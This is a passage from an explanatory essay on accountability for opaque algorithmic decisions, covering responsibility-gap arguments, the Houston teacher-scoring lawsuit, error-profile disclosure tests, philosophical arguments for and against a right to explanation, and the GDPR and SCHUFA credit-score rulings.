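2. If they based the decision on a system's output, they can explain and justify it only by explaining the output.
3. Nobody can explain the outputs of a deep learning system.
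4. People deserve to face consequences for an outcome only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it.
5. Nobody can foresee or control which outputs a deep learning system will produce.

If all five are true, a forum that investigates a bad decision will find nobody who can answer for it and nobody who deserves to face the consequences.

Suppose the bank has replaced its two-neuron network with one that has a billion weights, and turns down an applicant who would have repaid the loan. The applicant complains to an ombudsman, who questions everyone involved. The loan officer says the screen showed a refusal and the bank tells its staff to follow the screen. People who work with such systems are often in this position. Wood and Rebera point out that the person an organisation puts in charge of approving a system's outputs may lack the understanding or the power to intervene.

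The bank says it bought the network because the network predicted defaults better than staff did. It also says it chose the pass mark and checks the results every year, but it cannot explain why this applicant scored low. The developer says its engineers designed the network and the training procedure, but that the weights came from fitting the network to the bank's own records.

All three may be telling the truth, and the applicant still doesn't know why the bank refused. But the ombudsman has learned who chose the network, who set the pass mark and who holds the test results. These are facts about what people did, and Bovens's definition requires people to explain their conduct. So the argument depends heavily on its claim that nobody can justify a decision without explaining the output behind it. If the bank could justify the refusal in some other way, it could be accountable for a network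 that nobody understands.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The part of the argument about consequences goes back to *The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Matthias starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn what to expect through an operating manual, or through common knowledge in the case of candles, and this gives them control.

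People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts about it and can freely choose between it and some alternative. Matthias argues that nobody may meet these conditions when a machine learns. One of his examples is a lift system that uses a neural network to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The building's managers ran the lifts as the manufacturer intended. The manufacturer can reply that the system had adjusted its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the managers or the manufacturer, and calls such cases a responsibility gap. He thinks that society can't realistically give up these machines, so it must address the gap through its morals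 and laws.

Matthias describes neural networks as black boxes because people can find out what a network has learned only by testing it. But the lift example relies more on the fact that the system keeps learning while in use. If the bank stops training its network before using it, the network will give the same applicant the same score every time, and the bank can estimate from past borrowers how often it is wrong. An opaque system can therefore be fairly predictable, at least over many cases, while a program with readable rules could surprise its owners if it rewrote those rules every night.

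Matthias rejects this kind of statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't prevent errors in the rest. This seems too strict. If a drug company knew that one in a hundred patients would suffer a side effect, people would rightly blame it for selling the drug without a warning, even though it couldn't know which patients. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

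Another of Matthias's examples, a program that checks microscope images for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, counts against his conclusion even more clearly. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias infers that they cannot justly be blamed for a false alarm, since they had done their best to avoid the worse mistake. He may be right, but their reason for accepting false alarms is a justification, and a fairly good one. The designers could not foresee which healthy patients would receive a frightening diagnosis, but they did decide that there would be more such patients, and they could explain that decision to a medical authority.

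### One gap, several gaps or none

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that Matthias had described only one of four gaps. They call it the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot make sense of their own part in a decision or explain it to others, like the loan officer who can only point to the screen. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. The active responsibility gap is about the future. People who design and use these systems may not know their duties towards others, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

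Opacity contributes most directly to the two accountability gaps, because both are failures to explain. It matters less for active responsibility, since a bank can make a named manager responsible for checking the network's mistakes even if nobody there understands its weights. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that the gaps are real but reject the assumption that they have a single cause and a single remedy. The gaps can come from organisations and laws as well as technology, so explaining the network's outputs would leave some of them open.

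Others deny that there is a gap at all. Johannes Himmelreich, writing in 2019 about autonomous weapons, rejects the premise that nobody has control. A commander doesn't choose such a weapon's targets one by one but does control whether to send it out, and Himmelreich argues that this can be enough to make the commander responsible for the harm the weapon does. Similarly, a bank's directors control whether a neural network scores applicants at all. This reply deals with control better than with knowledge. Blaming the directors would still seem unfair if they had no way of finding out that the network was unreliable, though ignorance is a poor excuse if they could have tested it and didn't bother.

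Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), rejects the assumption that responsibility disappears when nobody fully meets the conditions for blame. People hold each other responsible by asking for reasons, expressing resentment, and demanding that someone put things right or behave differently in future, and they adapt these practices to new situations. An applicant can reasonably expect the bank to reopen the case and fix its procedure even if no employee deserves blame. This may not satisfy someone who wants to know who was at fault, but it is often sufficient for Bovens's kind of accountability, because an organisation can answer questions and pay compensation without anyone proving an individual guilty.

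### The Houston teachers

A lawsuit in Texas concerned teachers' scores that the school district itself could not explain. The Houston district rated its teachers with a program called EVAAS, from the software company SAS. The program estimated each teacher's contribution by comparing pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results. Courthouse News reports that, shortly after introducing the system in 2012, the district announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated the program as a trade secret and refused to tell either the teachers or the district how it worked.

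Seven teachers and their union sued. The American constitution forbids states from taking away someone's property, which can include a secure job, without due process. Due process normally includes a fair chance to contest the grounds for the decision, and the teachers said they could not contest a score they had no way of checking.

In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, magistrate judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. He rejected their other claims. One was that the scores were too irrational a basis for employment decisions, but Smith held that the constitution lets governments use fairly crude tools. On due process, he noted that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to faults in the code. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores. An expert working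 for the teachers had seen far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. Correcting even one error would have required SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

Smith did not want to force SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public agency's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy. The parties settled in October, before any trial. According to the union's press release, which the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017) reposted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union.

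The case supports a narrower link between opacity and due process than the argument from opacity requires. EVAAS is a statistical program, not a deep network, and the main obstacle was secrecy. The teachers mainly asked for a way to check the scores, which is different from an explanation of each score. Someone with the program and the data could have found a data-entry mistake by repeating the calculation, even without understanding every number in it. A published deep network would be easier to check in this way than a secret formula, since anyone with the weights can repeat its arithmetic. But repeating the arithmetic would not show that the score measured good teaching, which a teacher might well want to dispute too.

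The district also remained accountable even though it could not explain the scores. The judge treated that inability as a reason to rule against the district, which then had to pay legal costs and change its policy. This casts doubt on the premise that people are accountable only if they can explain their decision. On Bovens's definition, actors are accountable if they *have* to explain themselves to a forum that can act on what it hears, so those who have no explanation have failed to meet an obligation they still have. An unexplained decision leaves nobody accountable mainly when the forum accepts "we can't tell" as an excuse. Forums differ on this, and the Wisconsin court let Eric Loomis's sentence stand although nobody had told him how COMPAS weighed its factors. The Houston ruling is one trial judge's view, and because the case settled, no higher court reviewed it.

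### Proof of a fair procedure

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, proposed a way for decision-makers to answer for a system without revealing or explaining it. The article is about "procedural regularity", which means that a decision-maker fixed the rules in advance, applied the same rules to everyone, and did not change them for a particular person.

The bank could prove this with two cryptographic tools. Before it accepts any applications, it publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from its formula. The string doesn't reveal the formula, but it won't match if the bank later swaps in a different one. After each decision, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that the committed formula gives this result when applied to the applicant's data. The applicant can check the proof without learning the formula. A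 court or regulator that needs to judge the formula itself can have the bank reveal it.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to understand the formula, so in principle it works for a network with a billion weights as well as for one with two hidden neurons, although proofs for larger networks take more computing power. One of the article's examples is the American lottery for residence visas. In 2011 the State Department cancelled that year's draw because a programming error caused most of the winners to be picked from people who applied in the first two days. With a commitment and a proof, applicants could have checked whether the draw was random.

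Kroll and colleagues thus reject the premise that a decision-maker must explain an output to justify a decision. Their proof guards well against favouritism and secret changes to the rules, but officials can apply a bad rule with perfect regularity. A proof of procedural regularity would have shown that the wrongful refusals from Colorado's faulty benefits code followed the rules as coded. Kroll and colleagues therefore also ask designers to build systems that can prove other properties, such as the absence of certain kinds of discrimination. Somebody must first decide which properties matter, because cryptography can't determine that.

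### The decision to use the system

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues more generally against the idea that some systems are beyond understanding. An organisation that uses a system has judged it fit for some purpose, and must have had reasons that others can examine. Advertising companies, for instance, often cannot explain why a certain person saw a certain advert, but they can explain why they spend so much money on the software that chose it, because they measure how many people click.

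Outsiders can examine such reasons in two ways. They can ask how the organisation designed and chose the system, including what it was for, which alternatives the designers considered, and how they tested it. They can also measure what happens in use, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Kroll considers both more informative than an explanation of each output, which describes the mechanism and can make a badly designed system look reasonable. Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed people repay their loans more often. An explanation might correctly show that an applicant's clothes lowered the score. It matters more why the lender accepted the model, since good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and careful reviewers would have rejected it before use.

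Kroll answers the claim that nobody can foresee the outputs with a comparison to medicine. Doctors cannot predict how every patient will respond, but they must meet a standard of care, and others judge them by it. Kroll wants to apply the word "malpractice" in the same way to organisations that use inadequate technology. This counters Matthias because it makes people responsible for how carefully they acted, whether or not they could predict a particular result.

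An organisation may have had very thin reasons for its decision. Houston's district, for example, bought its scores from a respected company and never checked them. Kroll knows that many organisations document little, and treats this as grounds for suspicion, not as an excuse. Still, the argument shows only that somebody *could* be held to account. Kroll also warns that good evidence about a system will change nothing unless the authorities with the power to act on it do so.

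Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford expand on that warning in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. People may see exactly how a system harms them but have no power to stop it. A company can hide what matters by releasing far more documents than anyone could read. By the time someone understands the code, the company may have replaced it. Seeing inside a system is therefore not enough to hold it accountable. Ananny and Crawford argue that it is not strictly necessary either, because a system consists of people, data and institutions as well as code, and accountability requires looking across all of them. At the bank, an investigator might learn more by asking who profits from cautious lending and who can overrule the network than by studying its weights.

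Their article is more convincing on the first point, since it is easy to find cases where disclosure achieved nothing. But the Houston teachers did need some access, and the argument that seeing inside is not always necessary would have done little to help them. It is more useful to ask which information a forum needs for which purpose, and who should be allowed to withhold it.

### When should secrecy give way?

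Decision-makers who want to keep a system secret usually give one of two reasons. The first is that people who know the rules will game them, changing their behaviour to get a result they don't deserve. Kroll and colleagues accepted this reason for tax audits and airport security checks, where full disclosure would help the people the checks are meant to catch. The second is that competitors would copy the system. Both reasons can be honest, but a bank can also use either one to hide how poor its system is.

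*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes a test for telling these situations apart. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) who cannot fully observe what the agent does. A patient, for example, can't easily tell whether a dentist is recommending an unnecessary filling. Cofone and Strandburg treat decision-makers as agents of the public. Public agencies clearly fit this description, and the paper extends it to private lenders, landlords and employers because some laws, such as those against discrimination, give these firms duties towards everyone. A firm may be tempted to save money on accuracy, or to ignore mistakes that cost it nothing, and secrecy makes both harder to notice.

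The test first looks at what the decision-maker must always disclose, which is how favourable and unfavourable decisions are distributed across social groups and how often the system makes each kind of mistake for each group. Cofone and Strandburg call the pattern of mistakes an error profile. Publishing it doesn't show applicants how to cheat or competitors how to build the system. The following figures, invented for illustration, show what the bank might have to publish about two groups of 1,000 applicants.

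| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, wrongly refused | 70 (10%) | 175 (25%) |
| Applicants who would default | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, wrongly given a loan | 120 (40%) | 15 (5%) |
| All wrong decisions | 190 (19%) | 190 (19%) |
| Loans granted | 750 (75%) | 540 (54%) |

The next step is to judge how good the decisions are. If the system makes few mistakes of either kind for any group, there is little reason to suspect the decision-maker. If it makes many of both kinds for everyone, the decision-maker has to justify using it at all, perhaps as a cheap first selection before a careful review. Most systems fall in between, and for these the pattern of mistakes matters more than the total. The bank misjudges 19% of applicants in each group, so its overall accuracy looks fair. But its mistakes tend to benefit Group A, whose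 members often get loans they can't repay, and to harm Group B, whose members are two and a half times as likely as Group A's to be turned down when they would have repaid.

A pattern like this creates a presumption against the bank, which the bank can rebut by giving a good reason. Some lopsided patterns are justified. Criminal courts are supposed to let many guilty people go rather than convict an innocent one, and a food aid agency should prefer feeding a family that doesn't qualify to turning away one that does. The bank could say it has to be cautious with its money, but then it would need to explain why it is cautious only with Group B. If the reason is that it has less data on that group, the public can ask why it didn't collect more, since a bank with plenty of other customers loses little by turning good ones away.

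If the bank still wants to keep its formula secret, the next step is to examine its reasons. The bank may argue that applicants would game a disclosed formula, but Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument only under four conditions. The formula must measure creditworthiness imperfectly enough to leave room for cheating. The disclosed information must concern something applicants can change, which rules out their age or past convictions. The change must be worth the money or effort it takes, and it must improve the score without making the applicant more deserving. An applicant might learn that debt above 20,000 lowers the score. Paying off part of the debt would make the applicant a safer borrower, so it would not be gaming, but moving the debt into a relative's name for a month would be.

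Accurate systems are usually hard to game. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, hardly anyone will fake that to get the job. If it accepts a single ten-hour stint, many people will, but a single stint was a poor measure of devotion anyway. One exception is a gang's secret meeting place, which identifies members very reliably until they learn that the police are watching it.

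The error profile also helps show whether a decision-maker is really worried about gaming. The bank gives loans to 40% of the people in Group A who will default. If undeserved loans worried it that much, it would probably have done something about these. The worry is more believable for Group B, where the bank makes very few such mistakes. But the bank also wrongly refuses many people in Group B, and they could use the information to get loans they deserve.

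The main justification for trade secrecy is that firms won't invest in better systems if others can copy them at once. This is a fair argument for an accurate system that was expensive to develop, but a weak one for a poor system, which hardly deserves protection as an innovation. It is also weak when a government paid a contractor to build the system, because the price already covers the work.

If the bank's reasons fail, it has to disclose more, but not necessarily everything or to everyone. It might first publish where its data came from and what the network was trained to predict. If doubts remain, it could show the code to an independent auditor, a government agency, or a court that orders the parties to keep it confidential. Such an order might have given the Houston teachers more information while protecting SAS's secrets from competitors. But their expert had partial access and could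 not reproduce the scores, which suggests that partial access can be too little.

None of these steps requires explaining any individual output. Cofone and Strandburg argue that even a model nobody can interpret has a purpose, training data and an error profile that its owner can disclose. They also argue that owners sometimes choose such models when a simpler one would work nearly as well. Like Kroll, they reject the premise that nobody can be held accountable until someone can explain the output.

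The test is harder to apply than the table suggests because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can only estimate the figure of 175, for instance by lending to a random sample of people it would otherwise refuse. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a decision-maker with no idea of its error rates should not use the system for important decisions, and that a regulator can meanwhile easily observe who gets loans. But differences in who gets loans can also mislead if one group actually defaults more often.

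Even a complete error profile would not settle every dispute. If the two invented groups repaid at different rates, the standards of fairness that conflicted in the COMPAS dispute would conflict here too, and an honest lender could come under suspicion. This is tolerable because the lender would have to give an explanation, not pay a fine, but whoever judges the explanation would still have to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

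The test is also meant to judge a system, so it is less useful to a single applicant. The bank refuses 460 people in Group B, of whom 175 would have repaid. Any of the 460 could use the table to persuade a regulator to investigate the bank, but they could not learn from it whether they were among the 175 or what they would have to change to get a loan.

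## Are people owed an explanation of decisions made about them?

Whether a bank owes an explanation to someone it has refused a loan is partly a moral question and partly a legal one. A moral right to an explanation puts a burden on whoever has to give it, so defenders of the right have to show that the explanation matters enough to justify the trouble and expense, not just that it would be useful.

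Philosophers have defended a right to an explanation on several grounds. The choice of ground affects who can demand an explanation and what it has to contain.

### Speaking up for oneself

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest, try and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. He can't obey rules that he doesn't know, and he can't show that he has kept them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, calls what he lacks "informed self-advocacy". It consists of being able to have a say in the rules, to plan one's life so as to meet them, and to get mistakes put right afterwards. The argument for a right to explanation has four premises:

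1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they are subject to powerful institutions that they can't reasonably avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

The first premise applies to the state, and also to private firms that control something people can hardly do without, which in many countries includes credit.

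One objection to the third premise is that people need only evidence of unfair treatment, which is easier to supply than an explanation, but this is probably true of only some people. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Learning his score was enough for Behm, but probably only because of his father. Most applicants who learned that they had scored red would not know what the employer thought the test measured, or whether it was a good measure. They would need the employer's reasons for using the test before they could challenge it.

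Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it. For example, a bank might say that it seldom lends to people with debts over 20,000 because many such borrowers have defaulted. The applicant could then argue that the rule is unfair, or that the bank has counted a debt they had already repaid. A causal explanation, which is more useful for planning, describes what generally leads to the result the rule rewards, such as the habits and circumstances that help people repay loans. Neither kind of explanation traces how a particular output came about.

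One objection to the fourth premise is that a simple explanation of a complicated system may be too crude to help anyone, while a detailed one, tailored to each person, would be very expensive. Vredenburgh replies that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and that people should have free access to experts who can help them apply the description to their own case. Welfare caseworkers already give this kind of help. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form they had forgotten to sign.

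A general description of how decisions are made can be enough for people to find errors in their own cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money back from people on benefits after spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, which made people with seasonal jobs appear to have been earning while they were out of work. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could see what was wrong with their own debt notices without an individual explanation.

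But Robodebt used a simple rule with an obvious fault. A short summary of a network with a billion weights is only an approximation, and it may be wrong about a particular applicant. Vredenburgh accepts that this will sometimes happen and makes the right to an explanation depend on the stakes. The right bars an institution from using a system that nobody can explain well enough if the system imposes serious harms or withholds things people are entitled to, and those people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. If a system distributes benefits among competitors, a vaguer explanation is acceptable as long as it leaves no competitor at a disadvantage. If little is at stake, there is no right to an explanation.

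### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base another argument on the terms and conditions that people accept when they hand over their data. They point out that consent normally depends on an explanation given in advance. A patient, for example, agrees to an operation as the surgeon has described it. A company that uses machine learning can't describe its plans so precisely, because it is looking for patterns that nobody has specified. Its customers therefore agree to uses of their data that neither they nor the company can foresee.

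Kim and Routledge conclude that consent of this kind must work more like accepting a promise. By asking for consent, the company invites people to trust it with whatever comes up later. This trust is reasonable only if the company is prepared to answer for what it does. They argue that its readiness to explain its decisions afterwards gives people a unique assurance that it is. Without such readiness, they say, the original consent was incomplete.

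They derive two rights from this argument. People whom an automated decision has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial* explanation of what happened and why. Everyone else whose data the company uses has a right to an *updating* explanation, which helps them decide whether to keep trusting it. For instance, someone who has used a job-search site for a year might want to know whether her activity on other websites has affected the jobs it shows her.

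Kim and Routledge's main example of the remedial right is the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019. David Heinemeier Hansson received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said that it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge consider the bank's answer far too general, because a system can disadvantage women without using gender as an input. New York's financial regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency. An adequate explanation might have settled the matter in a few days.

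This argument covers fewer cases than Vredenburgh's. Defendants don't consent to a risk score, and people who depend on benefits have little choice about handing over their data. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that the right loses much of its basis where an organisation doesn't need consent. Their claim that explanations offer a unique assurance is also doubtful. A company could give people reason to trust it by submitting to independent audits, letting customers withdraw their data, or paying compensation for errors, and someone harmed by a decision might reasonably prefer compensation to an explanation.

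### Understanding one's own life

Other philosophers ground the right in agency, people's capacity to act on their own reasons and values. One of their cases concerns Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident in 2015 left him unable to walk, speak or look after himself. The building's manager had him screened with a program called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, offence or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The manager turned him down without knowing what he was supposed to have done, so his mother had nothing specific to contest.

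A woman in Arkansas lost a job offer because a background check confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced drug charges, but she at least knew which accusation she had to disprove.

On this view, people have a claim to information about a decision that seriously restricts them if the information would help them correct it or limit the damage. The claim is stronger if the system is presented as judging people for their own conduct, as a criminal record check is, and if it is prone to errors. People have a separate claim to understand important events in their lives, even if they can't change them. Arroyo had an interest in knowing that an automated check had kept her son out and had taken no account of his condition, whether or not she could have reversed the decision. This second claim covers far more cases, but it is easier to satisfy because it requires only the morally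 relevant facts, not technical detail.

A related argument compares withholding an explanation with lying. Liars prevent people from making up their own minds by controlling the information available to them. A doctor who recommends surgery and answers a patient's questions with a technical printout does something similar, perhaps without meaning to. The patient wants reasons for the operation, but the printout only lists causes inside a machine. The duty to answer therefore falls on the people who chose to rely on the system. It applies only if the matter is important to the person's life, unlike a music service's choice of song, and someone has the relevant knowledge or ought to have it.

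### Power and the public

*Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) observes that the debate has focused mainly on explanations for the people decisions are about. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that organisations that exercise governing power owe explanations primarily to the political community as a whole. Lazar defines governing power as the power to set, carry out and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Government agencies have it, and so do social media companies when they police what people may say.

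Lazar thinks that any power some people have over others needs a justification, because it threatens people's freedom, equality and ability to run their society together. Good results aren't enough to justify it, since people have reason to get rid of even a wise and kindly dictator. The power must also be legitimate, which for Lazar means that its holders keep to proper limits and procedures. Finally, they must have the authority to use it, which in a democracy comes from the citizens.

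Lazar adds that citizens must be able to find out whether these conditions hold. In his example, a town secretly uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders someone to pick up a piece of litter. The stranger really is a constable but can't prove it. Lazar argues that the order therefore gives nobody a reason to obey, so the town has failed to grant authority. Similarly, an agency that can't show that it follows proper rules lacks legitimacy, even if it does follow them.

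The explanations Lazar calls for are mostly about systems and need not include the technical workings of a model. A benefits agency should be able to show a reasonably competent citizen which rules it applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar people alike, and whether a trivial change in someone's data would have reversed the result. It should also be able to show who made which choices and who authorised them to. It doesn't have to explain every decision, but it must be able to explain a decision if asked.

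Lazar's argument is related to public reason, an older idea in political philosophy. John Rawls held that a state should justify its use of force with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Reuben Binns applied this idea to algorithms in 2018. Lazar is sympathetic but thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on the public record, where citizens can object to them. Lazar also insists that a justification can't replace an explanation, because an agency might be able to justify a decision it reached improperly, and the public has an interest in knowing how the agency reached it.

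One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual, because researchers can test treatments in trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. A court that detains a defendant before trial because of a risk score never finds out what that defendant would have done if released. This is a fair reply, but it implies that people can do without explanations where good tests exist and both sides want the same outcome. A lender falls between the doctor and the court, because it can at least check whether the borrowers it accepted repaid.

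Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean that the people subject to a power believe its use is rightful. On this account, even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who can't follow the reasons. Where explaining each decision isn't feasible, Abiri suggests publishing the principles a system is meant to follow, sending short, plain-language letters about important decisions, and offering a second review. These measures are sensible, but if legitimacy consists in what people believe, a soothing and false explanation could produce it too. Lazar's version avoids this problem by requiring people's understanding to be justified.

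The interests of the public and the individual can also differ. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk criticises explanations that tell people only what they would have to change to get a different result. Some American authorities use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Suppose parents learned from such a system that they could get their child back by moving house or having psychiatric treatment. They would know what to do, but they would have to rearrange their lives because of a system they couldn't question, and the state would gain power over them. Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system to the public by standards that citizens have settled politically. This would help citizens challenge a bad system, but the parents need both kinds of explanation, because they would still want to know how to get their child back.

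### The case against a right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that people have such a right in most cases. They consider a right to have individual decisions explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a general account of a whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in other areas. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

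The objection that explanations are superfluous has some force. A right to see and correct her file would have helped the woman in Arkansas more than an account of how the background check worked, and outsiders can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups. The argument that explanations are rarely needed is less convincing. Nobody can tell in advance which refusals an explanation would expose as mistaken, and someone like Arroyo, who doesn't know the grounds for a decision, can't show that hers is one of the rare cases. Similarly, everyone has a right to a fair trial, even though most defendants would be convicted after one. A better test is whether the benefit to the few who need an explanation justifies the burden of offering one to everybody, and the answer will vary with the decision.

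In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) raises a more basic doubt, about whether the explanations people want exist at all. Taylor argues that a good explanation of an automated decision has to identify what made the difference, at a level of detail that suits the person's purpose. If a mortgage applicant learns that a short loan history led to the refusal, that may be enough for planning the next application. But if the applicant wants to judge whether the refusal was fair, it also matters why loan history counts. A long history might indicate that someone handles credit responsibly, or it might merely be common among the wealthy.

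Taylor presents three problems with requiring explanations of automated decisions. Engineers may be unable to find out what made the difference to a complex system's decision. The system may have no reasons of the kind people are asking for, in which case the request is misplaced. And if companies had to supply such reasons, they would face far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever did. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, so that a system that keeps favouring the rich can be condemned for that alone, however it works internally.

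Whether anyone can find out what made the difference to a decision depends on the model and the available methods. The lack of reasons is a less serious problem than it looks, because the bank's staff can say why they think loan history matters, or admit that they don't know. Taylor considers this reply but objects that companies usually keep their reasons secret too. But that secrecy hardly counts against a right to an explanation, since it shows why people might need one.

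The demand for explanations is a less radical burden than Taylor suggests, because laws in several countries have long required some institutions to give reasons. Judging by outcomes also does little to help a person who wants to know what to do next, and Taylor admits it is unclear how well this approach would protect people's autonomy.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, challenge Vredenburgh's argument. They say that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. These two qualities conflict with accurate decisions in settings where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go along. An employer looking for someone to run a new kind of laboratory could fix a list of qualifications and score every candidate against it. Anyone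 could check the scores, but the list might exclude the best candidate because nobody had thought to include that person's strengths. Cordasco and Véliz find the same conflict in decisions made by humans and by AI systems. They conclude that an interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right to detailed explanations, because honoring such a right would make decisions worse, and that where people are owed detailed explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust.

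This is a good argument about hiring for unusual jobs. It is harder to say whether it applies to loans. The bank knows it wants to predict repayment, but it uses machine learning because it doesn't know all the signs that someone will repay. It could measure how much accuracy it would lose by using only signs it can explain. Vredenburgh's right to explanation also partly accommodates the objection, since it requires less detail where institutions distribute benefits among competitors.

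Some limits on a right to explanation are uncontroversial. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light, who needs no full explanation of the fine. The objections also defeat the most ambitious version of the right, which would entitle everyone to a complete account of how any system reached any output about them. They are much weaker against a narrower right. If a decision has serious consequences and people couldn't easily avoid being subject to it, they can reasonably demand to know the main grounds, the data used, why those grounds are supposed to matter, and how to challenge the result. The public can also still claim an account of the whole system, at least from bodies that govern, because that doesn't require anyone to explain an individual output.

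### The European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains most of the European rules on automated decisions, but the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which is not legally binding. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the organisation must still let people get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

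Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about such decisions when collecting their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for the same information at any time. In each case, people must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Recital 71 adds that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals, the introductory text that helps courts interpret the regulation, are not binding on their own.

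Goodman and Flaxman had based their 2016 claim about a right to explanation on the phrase about meaningful information. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects the data, before it has made a decision, so it can explain only the system at that point. They therefore concluded that the law promised only a general description. They also noted that lawmakers had moved the right to an explanation from the binding text to the recital during the negotiations. They thought the lack of a binding right was a weakness of the law and that such a right would be desirable.

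Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that this reading was too rigid. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also disputed the division between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because if a system always treats the same data the same way, a complete description of it lets people work out a specific decision in advance. An applicant who knew the formula for the small loan network could calculate the score before applying. For a network with a billion weights, this is possible only in theory, because the applicant would need the entire network.

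### Two rulings on credit scores

The European Court of Justice first had to decide who makes an automated decision. The German company SCHUFA calculates credit scores that banks and shops use. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA would not have been required to explain it.

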